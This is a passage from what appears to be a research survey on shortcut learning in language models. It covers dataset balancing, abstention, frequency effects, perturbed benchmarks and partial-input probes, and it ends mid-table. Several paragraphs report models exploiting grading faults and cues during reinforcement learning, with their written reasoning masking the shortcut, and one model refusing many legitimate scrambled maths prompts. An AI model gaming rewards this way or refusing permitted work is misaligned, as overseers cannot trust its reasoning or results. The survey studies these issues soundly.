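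BERT trained on the resulting data scored 82.8% on the hard part of SNLI's test set, up from 80.3%, and 88.1% on the whole test set, down from 90.5%. Scores rose by up to 13.3 points on tests of shortcuts based on sentence structure, such as HANS. BERT could therefore still learn the task when correlations were far weaker for both single words and pairs, but the gain on the hard part was small.

Some loss on the ordinary test is expected because the shortcuts work there. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes the same trade-off across existing methods and adds that a spurious correlation can sometimes be useful context. Researchers still try to balance data by selecting examples. The method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* outperforms leading alternatives while training on as little as 10% of the original data.

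### Default assumptions

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing would be undesirable even if it succeeded. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, and by one estimate only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit. Readers fill the gaps with default assumptions.

The main example is the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" In 2022, with no further context, the sensible answer was Joe Biden. The answer is Donald Trump if the conversation is about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*.

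Suppose a training set contains the question "Who is the US president?" 100 times without a date, with the answer "Biden" 90 times and "Trump" 10 times. A model that learns to answer "Biden" by default is right in 90 cases. If a builder balances the two answers, the model can only guess between them. It could still learn who was president in a stated year, as Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge, but it would have no default answer for the many questions that don't state one.

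Common sense also relies on defaults that have exceptions. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras, but a story can contain an unwanted gift or a tiny elephant. Schwartz and Stanovsky want a model to know what usually holds and to set it aside when the context contradicts it. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, where defaults do harm. There they welcome balancing even if it is incomplete.

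An experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that balancing erases less than this argument implies. They balanced MultiNLI for a meaningless "!!" and, separately, for the share of words that the two sentences have in common. They then scored how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from RoBERTa's internal representations, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. The score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, but the score for word overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6. After balancing, "!!" was no longer useful for predicting the answer, but the model still needed word overlap, which affects the answer in combination with other features.

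Balancing is therefore unlikely to make a model forget what "not" means, since the rest of the sentence shows what "not" does. But nothing else in the undated question about the president determines the answer, so balancing the answers removes the default from that training set. The model can then learn the default only from other text.

Defaults also go out of date. A model that learned in 2022 to answer "Joe Biden" when asked who the president is would be wrong in 2026. Defaults can also be dangerous when a wrong answer could cause serious harm. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model that assumed an average weight could recommend a harmful dose, so it should ask how much the dog weighs.

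Schwartz and Stanovsky say that answering from a default is desirable in many cases, but they also recommend that a model abstain or ask when the context is insufficient. They don't draw a firm line between the two situations, and they describe knowing when an educated guess is reasonable as an open research question.

### What became of the alternatives

Instead of balancing data, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend training on data with richer contexts, building models that can abstain or ask the user, and using few-shot learning, in which a general model gets a handful of examples rather than further training on a large dataset. They do not present any of these ideas as new.

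The shift to few-shot use has largely happened. In 2022, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, training a separate copy on each dataset. As Kirichenko and colleagues describe, developers now typically train one general model to follow instructions, then train it to produce answers people prefer, and then reward it for answers that a program can check. Users describe a task to that model in words. The model may never be trained on a benchmark's training set, so it has less opportunity to learn that benchmark's artifacts.

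However, large-scale fine-tuning has moved into the developers' own training, where a model can also be rewarded for using a shortcut, as with the mathematics problems whose numbers matched their answers. Schwartz and Stanovsky also warned that a model can pick up spurious correlations from its pretraining text.

To provide richer contexts, they wanted builders to deliberately add negation, humour, sarcasm and metaphor to both pretraining text and labelled datasets. It is hard to tell how far developers have done this, because the leading ones publish little about their training data.

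Abstention has made the least progress. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell whether the writer was pleased, but the model labeled the sentence "positive" with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the words that most influenced it. They argue that a model with only two labels to choose from is not penalized for guessing.

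*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about current models. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that HellaSwag and three other prominent benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

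Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Larger models abstained barely more often than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning did 24% worse on average than the versions without that training.

Newer models still guess instead of abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that process images and text on instructions for a robot. The models abstained 2.6% of the time when an instruction could refer to more than one object, and 41.3% of the time when the object was missing.

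Telling a model about the stakes only partly helps. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the stated confidence threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that never answers. Training can teach abstention more directly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to decline questions with missing information and to name what is missing, whereas the comparison models invented it.

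### A test set does not have to teach

The case against balancing is about training sets. Schwartz and Stanovsky advise researchers to stop building large training sets and build large test sets instead, because large test sets give more reliable comparisons. Much of their argument against balancing is weaker for test sets.

The objection about lost defaults doesn't apply to balanced test sets, because scoring a finished model doesn't change the model. Suppose every question in a test names a year, and "Biden" and "Trump" are each correct half the time. A model that always gives its default answer scores 50%, while one that uses the year can score 100% and still have its default for undated questions.

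In the exclusive-or example, a model that has learned the rule elsewhere scores 100% on the four original examples, even though neither bit alone predicts the label. Only the fully balanced set of eight is useless as a test, because any answer to a given input is right once and wrong once.

The argument from the four phrases does apply to test sets. If the test contains the same four phrases as the training set, the memorising model scores 100%, so the test has to include something like "not very good" to reveal the memorisation. As a related safeguard, Gardner and colleagues suggest using different processes to collect the training and test data, so that patterns in one are less likely to predict labels in the other.

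Balancing a test too much can also stop it from measuring the intended ability. A test of common sense has to reward the answer that elephants are taller than zebras. If half the items described miniature elephants, the test would mostly measure careful reading. This wouldn't harm the model, but the score would no longer show whether the model makes sensible default assumptions.

In a later paper, *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that balancing a training set hides its remaining biases, which makes it harder to tell whether a model can overcome them. They propose training on the examples that follow a dataset's common patterns and testing on those that break them. They recommend dividing existing data this way only as an additional test, and they don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

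One of their methods groups similar examples and treats those with an unusual label for their group as pattern-breaking. RoBERTa trained on all of MultiNLI scored 71.9% on pattern-breaking test examples. It scored the same after training on a random 79% of the data, but only 50.5% when the 21% left out were the pattern-breaking examples. Leaving those out also cut its accuracy from 56.5% to 2.9% on the HANS sentence pairs where shared words mislead.

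In the four datasets Reif and Schwartz studied, returning a fifth of the removed examples closed about half the gap, but returning 70% did not close it completely. So the balance of a training set matters, and the first few exceptions help most. They conclude that collecting more exceptions is not enough and that models also need better ways of learning from biased data.

### Where the three views part

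Part of the disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. Gardner and colleagues want to know whether a model can combine words into meanings, so they remove anything that lets it avoid this. Schwartz and Stanovsky also care about how a model interprets a text when part of the context is missing, which a test can't measure if every item supplies the context. Eisenstein cares whether a model will work in a new setting, and argues that the frequencies of words and constructions tend to change between settings, while basic facts about the language mostly stay the same.

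The papers differ in how they treat defaults, such as the assumption that "amazing" signals praise. Gardner and colleagues would control for the link between the word and praise. Eisenstein would not treat that link as the same kind as the one between "pizza" and praise. Schwartz and Stanovsky would let a model start from the link and teach it about negation and sarcasm.

The views differ most on training data. Gardner and colleagues presume that a competent model needs balanced examples for both training and testing. Schwartz and Stanovsky reject balanced training data for everything except social stereotypes. Eisenstein would have builders focus on features like "pizza" in both training and test data. This is less likely to remove a useful default, because the name of a food indicates nothing about a review except what the local diners happen to like.

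## Whether larger models and more data end the reliance

While researchers argued about balancing datasets, developers trained larger models on more text. On the optimistic view, this broad pretraining supplies the exceptions that narrow datasets lack. According to Gardner and colleagues' analysis, more data from one process doesn't remove that process's bias, but pretraining text comes from many processes. For example, the crowdworkers who wrote MultiNLI produced few pairs with similar words but different meanings, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", while ordinary text contains many passives that a model has to interpret correctly to predict what follows.

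The opposing view is that models still learn unintended patterns, but from different sources. Some words, numbers and tasks are far more common than others in pretraining text. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give good answers, has its own artifacts. Training also still favours simple rules wherever they predict the answer.

### What pretraining adds to a few exceptions

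Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found partial support for the optimistic view in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned models of different sizes on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pretrained | none | 67.9 | 49.9 |
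| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Larger models and more text both helped. To find out why, Tu and colleagues looked for training examples that break the shared-words rule. By their count, MultiNLI has 727 examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it (the HANS study had counted 261). They ranked the non-entailment examples by word overlap and removed them, starting with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference.

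Pretraining had therefore helped these models learn from exceptions already in the task data, rather than teaching them to avoid the shortcut. The 6.4% comes to about 25,000 examples, so pairs with only partial overlap probably helped too.

Some exceptions are also harder to learn than others. A dataset for detecting duplicate questions on Quora contains 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. Tu and colleagues trained models on that dataset and tested them on pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The best pretrained model scored 42.6%, hardly more than the 40.6% of BERT without pretraining. Training directly on nearly 12,000 such pairs raised accuracy slowly to around 90%, whereas training on the same number of HANS pairs quickly raised accuracy on HANS to 100%. HANS sentences come from a few templates and are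 less than half as long.

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who ends training when accuracy on the ordinary test set levels off may therefore do so before the exceptions have had their full effect.

These models were tiny by current standards, and each learned from one dataset at a time. Outside researchers don't have the training data for a leading model of 2026, so they can't repeat the removal experiment on it and have to judge it by what it can do.

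### Problems whose answers nobody had published

A model can't copy an answer that isn't in its training text. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Contributors often started from a problem in one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one paper contains a calculation for black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem is the four-dimensional case. One of that paper's authors took about a day to adapt the calculation.

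The researchers tested agents, which combine a language model with tools for tasks such as running code. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

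Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions. With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which no agent solved.

These problems also test reliance on familiar solutions, because contributors wrote them so that the published formula gives a wrong answer. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Opus took its starting values from a relevant paper, although the question specified different ones. It didn't make this mistake without web search. Astra solved both problems. The models come from different companies, so the comparison can't show that size made the difference, but it does show that a current model can avoid following a misleading precedent across a wide range of specialised problems.

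Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. They also infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, because scores hardly changed without web search. One problem uses notation that a person could understand only by looking up a particular paper. However, the problems test whether the solver can adapt formulas, so remembering them is not the kind of shortcut that matters here.

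Solving an open problem is stronger evidence against copying, since nobody knew the solution. Chandra and colleagues cite two open problems that AI agents have solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI released a proof in September 2026 that they can. The other is a conjecture that, in a grid where each link is open at random, no infinite connected cluster exists at the threshold above which one appears. Both solutions come with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step.

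A model that only matched surface patterns to familiar answers could not have produced these proofs, so shortcuts can't fully explain what current models do. But the proofs don't show that models have stopped using shortcuts. A proof checker rejects failed attempts, so a model needs to succeed only once in many tries, whereas a benchmark score depends on how the model usually behaves. An open problem also has no known answer for an artifact to give away, so solving one reveals little about what the same model does when an easy cue is available. The physics collection is more informative on this point because each agent had only one attempt per problem and published formulas could mislead it.

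### Accuracy that follows frequency

The first evidence for the opposing view came from arithmetic. In the 2022 paper *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, including Gardner, tested GPT-J-6B, whose 800 GB of training text is public. They counted how often each number occurred in that text and asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50.

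With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B answered 35.9% of multiplication problems correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems whose first number was among the most frequent tenth in its training data than on those whose first number was among the least frequent tenth. On addition problems, it answered 88.2% correctly, and the gap was 16.8 points. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J-6B's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points.

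Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. 24 also has many small factors, while 23 is prime, so the experiment doesn't fully separate frequency from difficulty. The gap was very small for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned this rule, though they may also have counted the wrong terms.

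In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) controlled for difficulty better. They predicted that a model trained to guess the next word would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

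The frequency of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though decoding takes the same steps. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was shifted by 13. When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The same team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but partly because the tests were too easy for it. On a harder sorting test, where every word in the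 list began with "i", it was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it generated far more text before answering when it had to use the second letters. Two versions of a task can therefore differ in difficulty for a model even when it scores near 100% on both.

These results are dated and may not describe current agents. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run code, which decodes an improbable message as easily as a probable one, and the agents in the physics study could do that. Written guidance can also reduce the effect. *Strategy-Induct*, a 2026 method that has a model write out a strategy for a task before attempting it, brought larger gains on rare cipher shifts than on common ones, though the models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. A useful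 replication would test 2026 models with and without code, on problems hard enough that they still make mistakes.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) examines the influence of training text more directly, by comparing small open models' predictions with counts from that text. If a phrase occurs 100 times in the training text and "city" follows it 30 times, the count-based prediction for "city" is 0.3. A model with no limits on what it could represent would minimise its training loss by reproducing these ratios exactly.

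Izzo tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on phrases from their training text, chosen to include both rare and common ones. For 20% of the sample, the models' predictions matched the counts in that text almost perfectly, and agreement generally increased with model size and the amount of training. The closer match isn't necessarily a fault, because the counts are the best prediction for phrases that came from the training text. Izzo points out that counts can't explain everything a language model does, since it can make sensible predictions for sequences that never occurred in training.

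In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) changed the training text. They measured how well it matched a benchmark's vocabulary with the cross-entropy −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is the word w's share of the benchmark's words and P(w) is its share of the training text. A drop of one bit means that the geometric mean frequency of the benchmark's words in the training text has doubled.

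In one study, researchers ranked the documents in a web collection by how well they matched seven benchmarks, kept different shares from the top of the ranking, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text from each selection. In one of two collections, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose as the selection became stricter, by about 14 percentage points per bit. The average on four other tasks showed no such trend. Documents that share words with a science quiz also tend to contain science, so the models may have gained relevant knowledge as well as familiarity with the vocabulary. In either case, a higher score on the seven benchmarks did not indicate a generally better model.

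### Familiar problems with one change

A model that answers a well-known question from memory should keep giving the old answer after a detail changes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with images. They gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards, then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs, stripes or pieces. The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered images and 1.01% on the three-legged birds.

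The models could have earned their perfect score on unaltered images without counting, because "two" is the right answer for any ordinary bird. If they had merely counted badly on the altered images, their wrong answers would have varied, but 75.7% of all answers to those images matched the familiar fact. Printing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, while removing the background raised it by 21 points.

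Vo and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the models relied on what they had learned about such subjects. Weak vision may be part of the cause. A model that can't reliably detect the legs in an image has to use a default, and two legs is the sensible default for a bird.

Some language models of 2026 have done much better on altered text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or writing the text in a zigzag. They always told the model how to undo the change. The changes had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the accuracy of open-weight models fell by up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

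Some of the open-weight models' losses may come from the length of their answers, because Golikov and colleagues marked any answer longer than about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) as wrong. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that these models depend little on the usual wording, but they don't rule out memorization. Scrambling a problem leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that has unscrambled a published problem could still remember its solution.

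Changing the numbers in a problem makes the remembered answer wrong, but it can also make the arithmetic harder, as Golikov and colleagues point out, so a drop in accuracy has at least two explanations. MATH-Perturb pairs difficult competition problems with a simple and a hard alteration of each. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple alterations and 84% of the hard ones. Compared with its solutions to the original problems, the mix of techniques changed more on the hard alterations than on the simple ones, and the same was true of all five other models. The drop alone is therefore poor evidence that a model reused a learned technique where it no longer applies, which is how earlier researchers had interpreted such drops.

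Altered items can also be faulty. *FaithformBench* (2026) used automatic changes meant to make correct mathematical statements false. According to three language models used as judges, these changes failed more often on difficult mathematics than on grade-school problems. If an altered benchmark has the same weakness, its wrong reference answers will be concentrated among the hardest items, where readers can easily mistake the resulting mismatches for failures of reasoning.

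Some recent designs guard against this. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from 100 grade-school problems, alters them in seven ways at five strengths, and keeps only the versions that pass a validity check. For *GTBench* (2026), an expert in graph theory altered nine problems without changing their difficulty and wrote new answers. An expert's work makes each problem more trustworthy, but with only nine problems, a single answer changes the score by 11 points.

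### Patterns planted in post-training data

Researchers rarely know which artifacts a developer's post-training data contain. For *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) therefore added their own to the training data. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on mathematics, questions about a passage, and instructions with constraints. Either 10% or 90% of the training examples followed an added pattern, such as correct answers that always included a date.

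They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce good answers, while DPO and KTO also use answers marked as worse. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of nine patterns, three model sizes, three methods and two shares of examples containing the pattern (10% and 90%). The table shows average accuracy at each share for seven of the patterns.

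| Planted pattern | SFT (%) | KTO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain words in the solution | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Maths: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Passages: certain words in the answer | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
| Passages: a date in the answer | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Passages: answer found late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
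| Passages: the answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Instructions: a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and some are increases. The large drops are in the passage task, where supervised fine-tuning had the highest score when there were few planted examples but also fell the most when there were many. On the other two instruction patterns, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so those tests provide almost no information.

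Larger models were not consistently more robust. When "no answer" was the correct response in 90% of the examples, supervised fine-tuning lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 47.2% to 7.0%, while the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 44.2% to 12.2%. Under KTO, the largest model lost only about 3 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost almost 23. Shuieh and colleagues think larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

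Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of reliance in this experiment. A model may have learned to put a date in every answer without its score changing, as long as the answers are still correct. The comparison includes no models trained without the pattern, so it can't show the effect of the first 10%.

Zhang and colleagues measured reliance more directly in their reinforcement-learning experiment, in which problem numbers matched the answers. They classed a solution as a shortcut if the model was right with the cue and wrong without it. They also deliberately introduced a grading fault that rewarded any answer divisible by five, as well as correct answers. In both cases, models that had taken a shortcut tended to be confident of their final answer near the start of their written reasoning, before the steps that supposedly led to it.

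A detector based on this early confidence identified shortcuts in the numbered problems with an F1 of 0.904 for a model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, scored 0.622, so the reasoning can look sound even when the answer came from the cue. But the detector needs the model's internal probabilities, which users of a commercial model often can't obtain.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

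In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should follow psychologists who study infants and animals by listing the other strategies that could produce a success and designing a control for each.

Her group did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They asked o3 and two other reasoning models for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules used the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, though the designers had meant those numbers to be arbitrary. The stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, so they probably give some indication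 of how the models reached their answers.

The main control for altered problems is a group with no memory of the originals. Suppose a model solves 95% of the well-known originals and 80% of the altered problems, while people who have seen neither set solve 75% and 65%. The altered set is 10 points harder for these people, so memory could explain roughly 5 points of the model's 15-point drop. This estimate is rough because differences near the top of the scale are harder to compare. Matching individual problems for difficulty would be safer.

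Another check is to look at the wrong answers, as Vo and colleagues did. If most of them match the answers to the original problems, the model probably relied on memory, but if they are scattered, harder or faulty items are a better explanation.

These controls can show whether one model relies on a pattern, but not whether scale ends the reliance. To test that, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same known text, with a planted pattern that holds in, for example, 0%, 90% or 99% of the relevant examples. They would then compare each model's accuracy on test items that follow the pattern with its accuracy on equally difficult items that break it.

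If the gap closes as the models grow while the share of exceptions stays the same, model size is ending the reliance. If it closes only when the data contain more exceptions, the variety of the data is responsible. Tu and colleagues varied the share of exceptions but used only small models, and Shuieh and colleagues varied model size but had no baseline without the pattern. Only a developer could run the full experiment at the scale of GPT-6 Astra, and it would have to plant the pattern before pretraining.

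## Whether success on part of a question shows a flawed benchmark

Anyone can hide part of a question and see whether a model still finds the answer, whereas few researchers can plant a pattern in a leading model's pretraining text. Researchers did this with sentence pairs in 2018, using hypothesis-only classifiers that were given just one sentence of each pair. They now show language models the answer options without the question, or the question without its image, and the models often score far above chance. Some researchers take this as evidence of a flawed benchmark, while others think it can reflect the knowledge that the benchmark should test.

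Much of the dispute comes from confusing three claims: that a pattern in the benchmark predicts the answers, that a model can learn the pattern, and that the models under test use it when they see the whole question. A partial-input probe that beats chance supports the first claim, and supports the second only for the probe's own model. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) illustrates why this doesn't establish the third claim with the example of a person learning a task. Someone who sees the examples without their context can learn only the giveaways, but may still learn to do the task properly if the context is included.

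### Options without questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used each benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test questions and tested on the other half.

The last column of the table adjusts their scores for lucky guesses. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest with probability c of being right, it scores k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (score − c) / (1 − c).

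| Benchmark | Content | Chance (%) | Options only (%) | Adjusted for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro | College-level questions about images | 10 | 51 | 46 |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, compared with MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The adjusted score is much higher on MMLU-Pro, even though more options should make guessing harder. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the increase fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that machine-written hypotheses were easier to classify than human-written ones.

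These scores are lower bounds on how well a classifier could separate right options from wrong ones. For a two-option benchmark, the highest possible accuracy is (1 + V) / 2, where V is the total variation distance between the data with the right option first and the data with the right option second. V runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap), and the 83% on TruthfulQA v2 implies a V of at least 0.66. The score depends heavily on the probe. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro options, without fine-tuning it, it scored 23%.

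The fine-tuned model was trained on the answer options without the questions, so it had to find whatever distinguishes the right options from the wrong ones. A general model that sees the question can answer it without this shortcut. Chandak and colleagues accept that such a model won't always use the shortcut, so the scores they report don't show how much any published result depends on it.

A model can do well on this probe only if the options have content of their own. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on Ukraine's examination for judges, in which most options are complete legal statements. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording of the civil code. A model that knows the code can reject that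 option without reading the question. On LEXam, a legal benchmark whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question, accuracy on the same probe was no better than chance.

### Questions without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail to notice a missing image. They wrote 200 questions about images but didn't attach the images. The leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked which celestial object the picture showed, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

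Asadi and colleagues then ran four of these models on six visual benchmarks, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

They also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

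This result shows that a small model can learn to get many ReXVQA answers from the wording of the questions. Scoring higher than the radiologists on this benchmark is therefore no evidence of skill at reading X-rays. But the radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither had the leading models. The experiment doesn't show that those models ignore the X-rays when they have them.

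### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need their image by removing the image and telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. In most categories of three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Builders who use such a prompt may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

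Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model is more conservative when it treats its answer as a guess, relying on obvious clues in the text, and that it also uses subtler patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though it had an image. In support, they report that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. They describe this explanation as an inference that needs further tests.

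The extra instruction might also have lowered accuracy for simpler reasons. It told GPT-5.1 to answer from its knowledge and give a reason, and a model may refuse more often when told that the image is missing. Ovcharov varied the wording more widely in his options-only test. GPT-5.6's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 47.9% when the prompt called the test a guessing task, and to 46.3% when it simply instructed the model to choose one option. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy varied by only 3.3 points across the five wordings. The comparison is loose because none of his prompts falsely implied that an image was present, but it suggests that a drop of a few points needn't mean a different way of reasoning.

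In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model can answer without the image in two ways. It can answer from the text alone, or it can form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Cleaning up a benchmark's text would help only with the first. The researchers looked for traces of this behaviour inside two open models that were given the image. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations distinguished "mirage-like" responses from others with 57% to 75% accuracy on matched examples, where guessing gives 50%.

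However, Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. A response would also meet this definition if the model used the X-ray to confirm what it would have guessed without it. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

### What the 70% to 80% measures

The figure of 70% to 80% is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. This ratio does not correct for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions with the images and can only guess without them. It still scores 25%, so it appears to keep 25/60, or 42%, of its accuracy.

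Random guessing scores higher when questions have fewer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Random guessing would get about 50% of them right, which is 67% of the score of a model that got 75% right with the scans. This format may be one reason the medical benchmarks had the highest ratios.

A fairer measure subtracts chance accuracy from both scores before dividing. Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. The table uses a chance accuracy of 20% for the five-option benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA (medicine), and 25% for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro that they used.

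| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Plain ratio (%) | After subtracting chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
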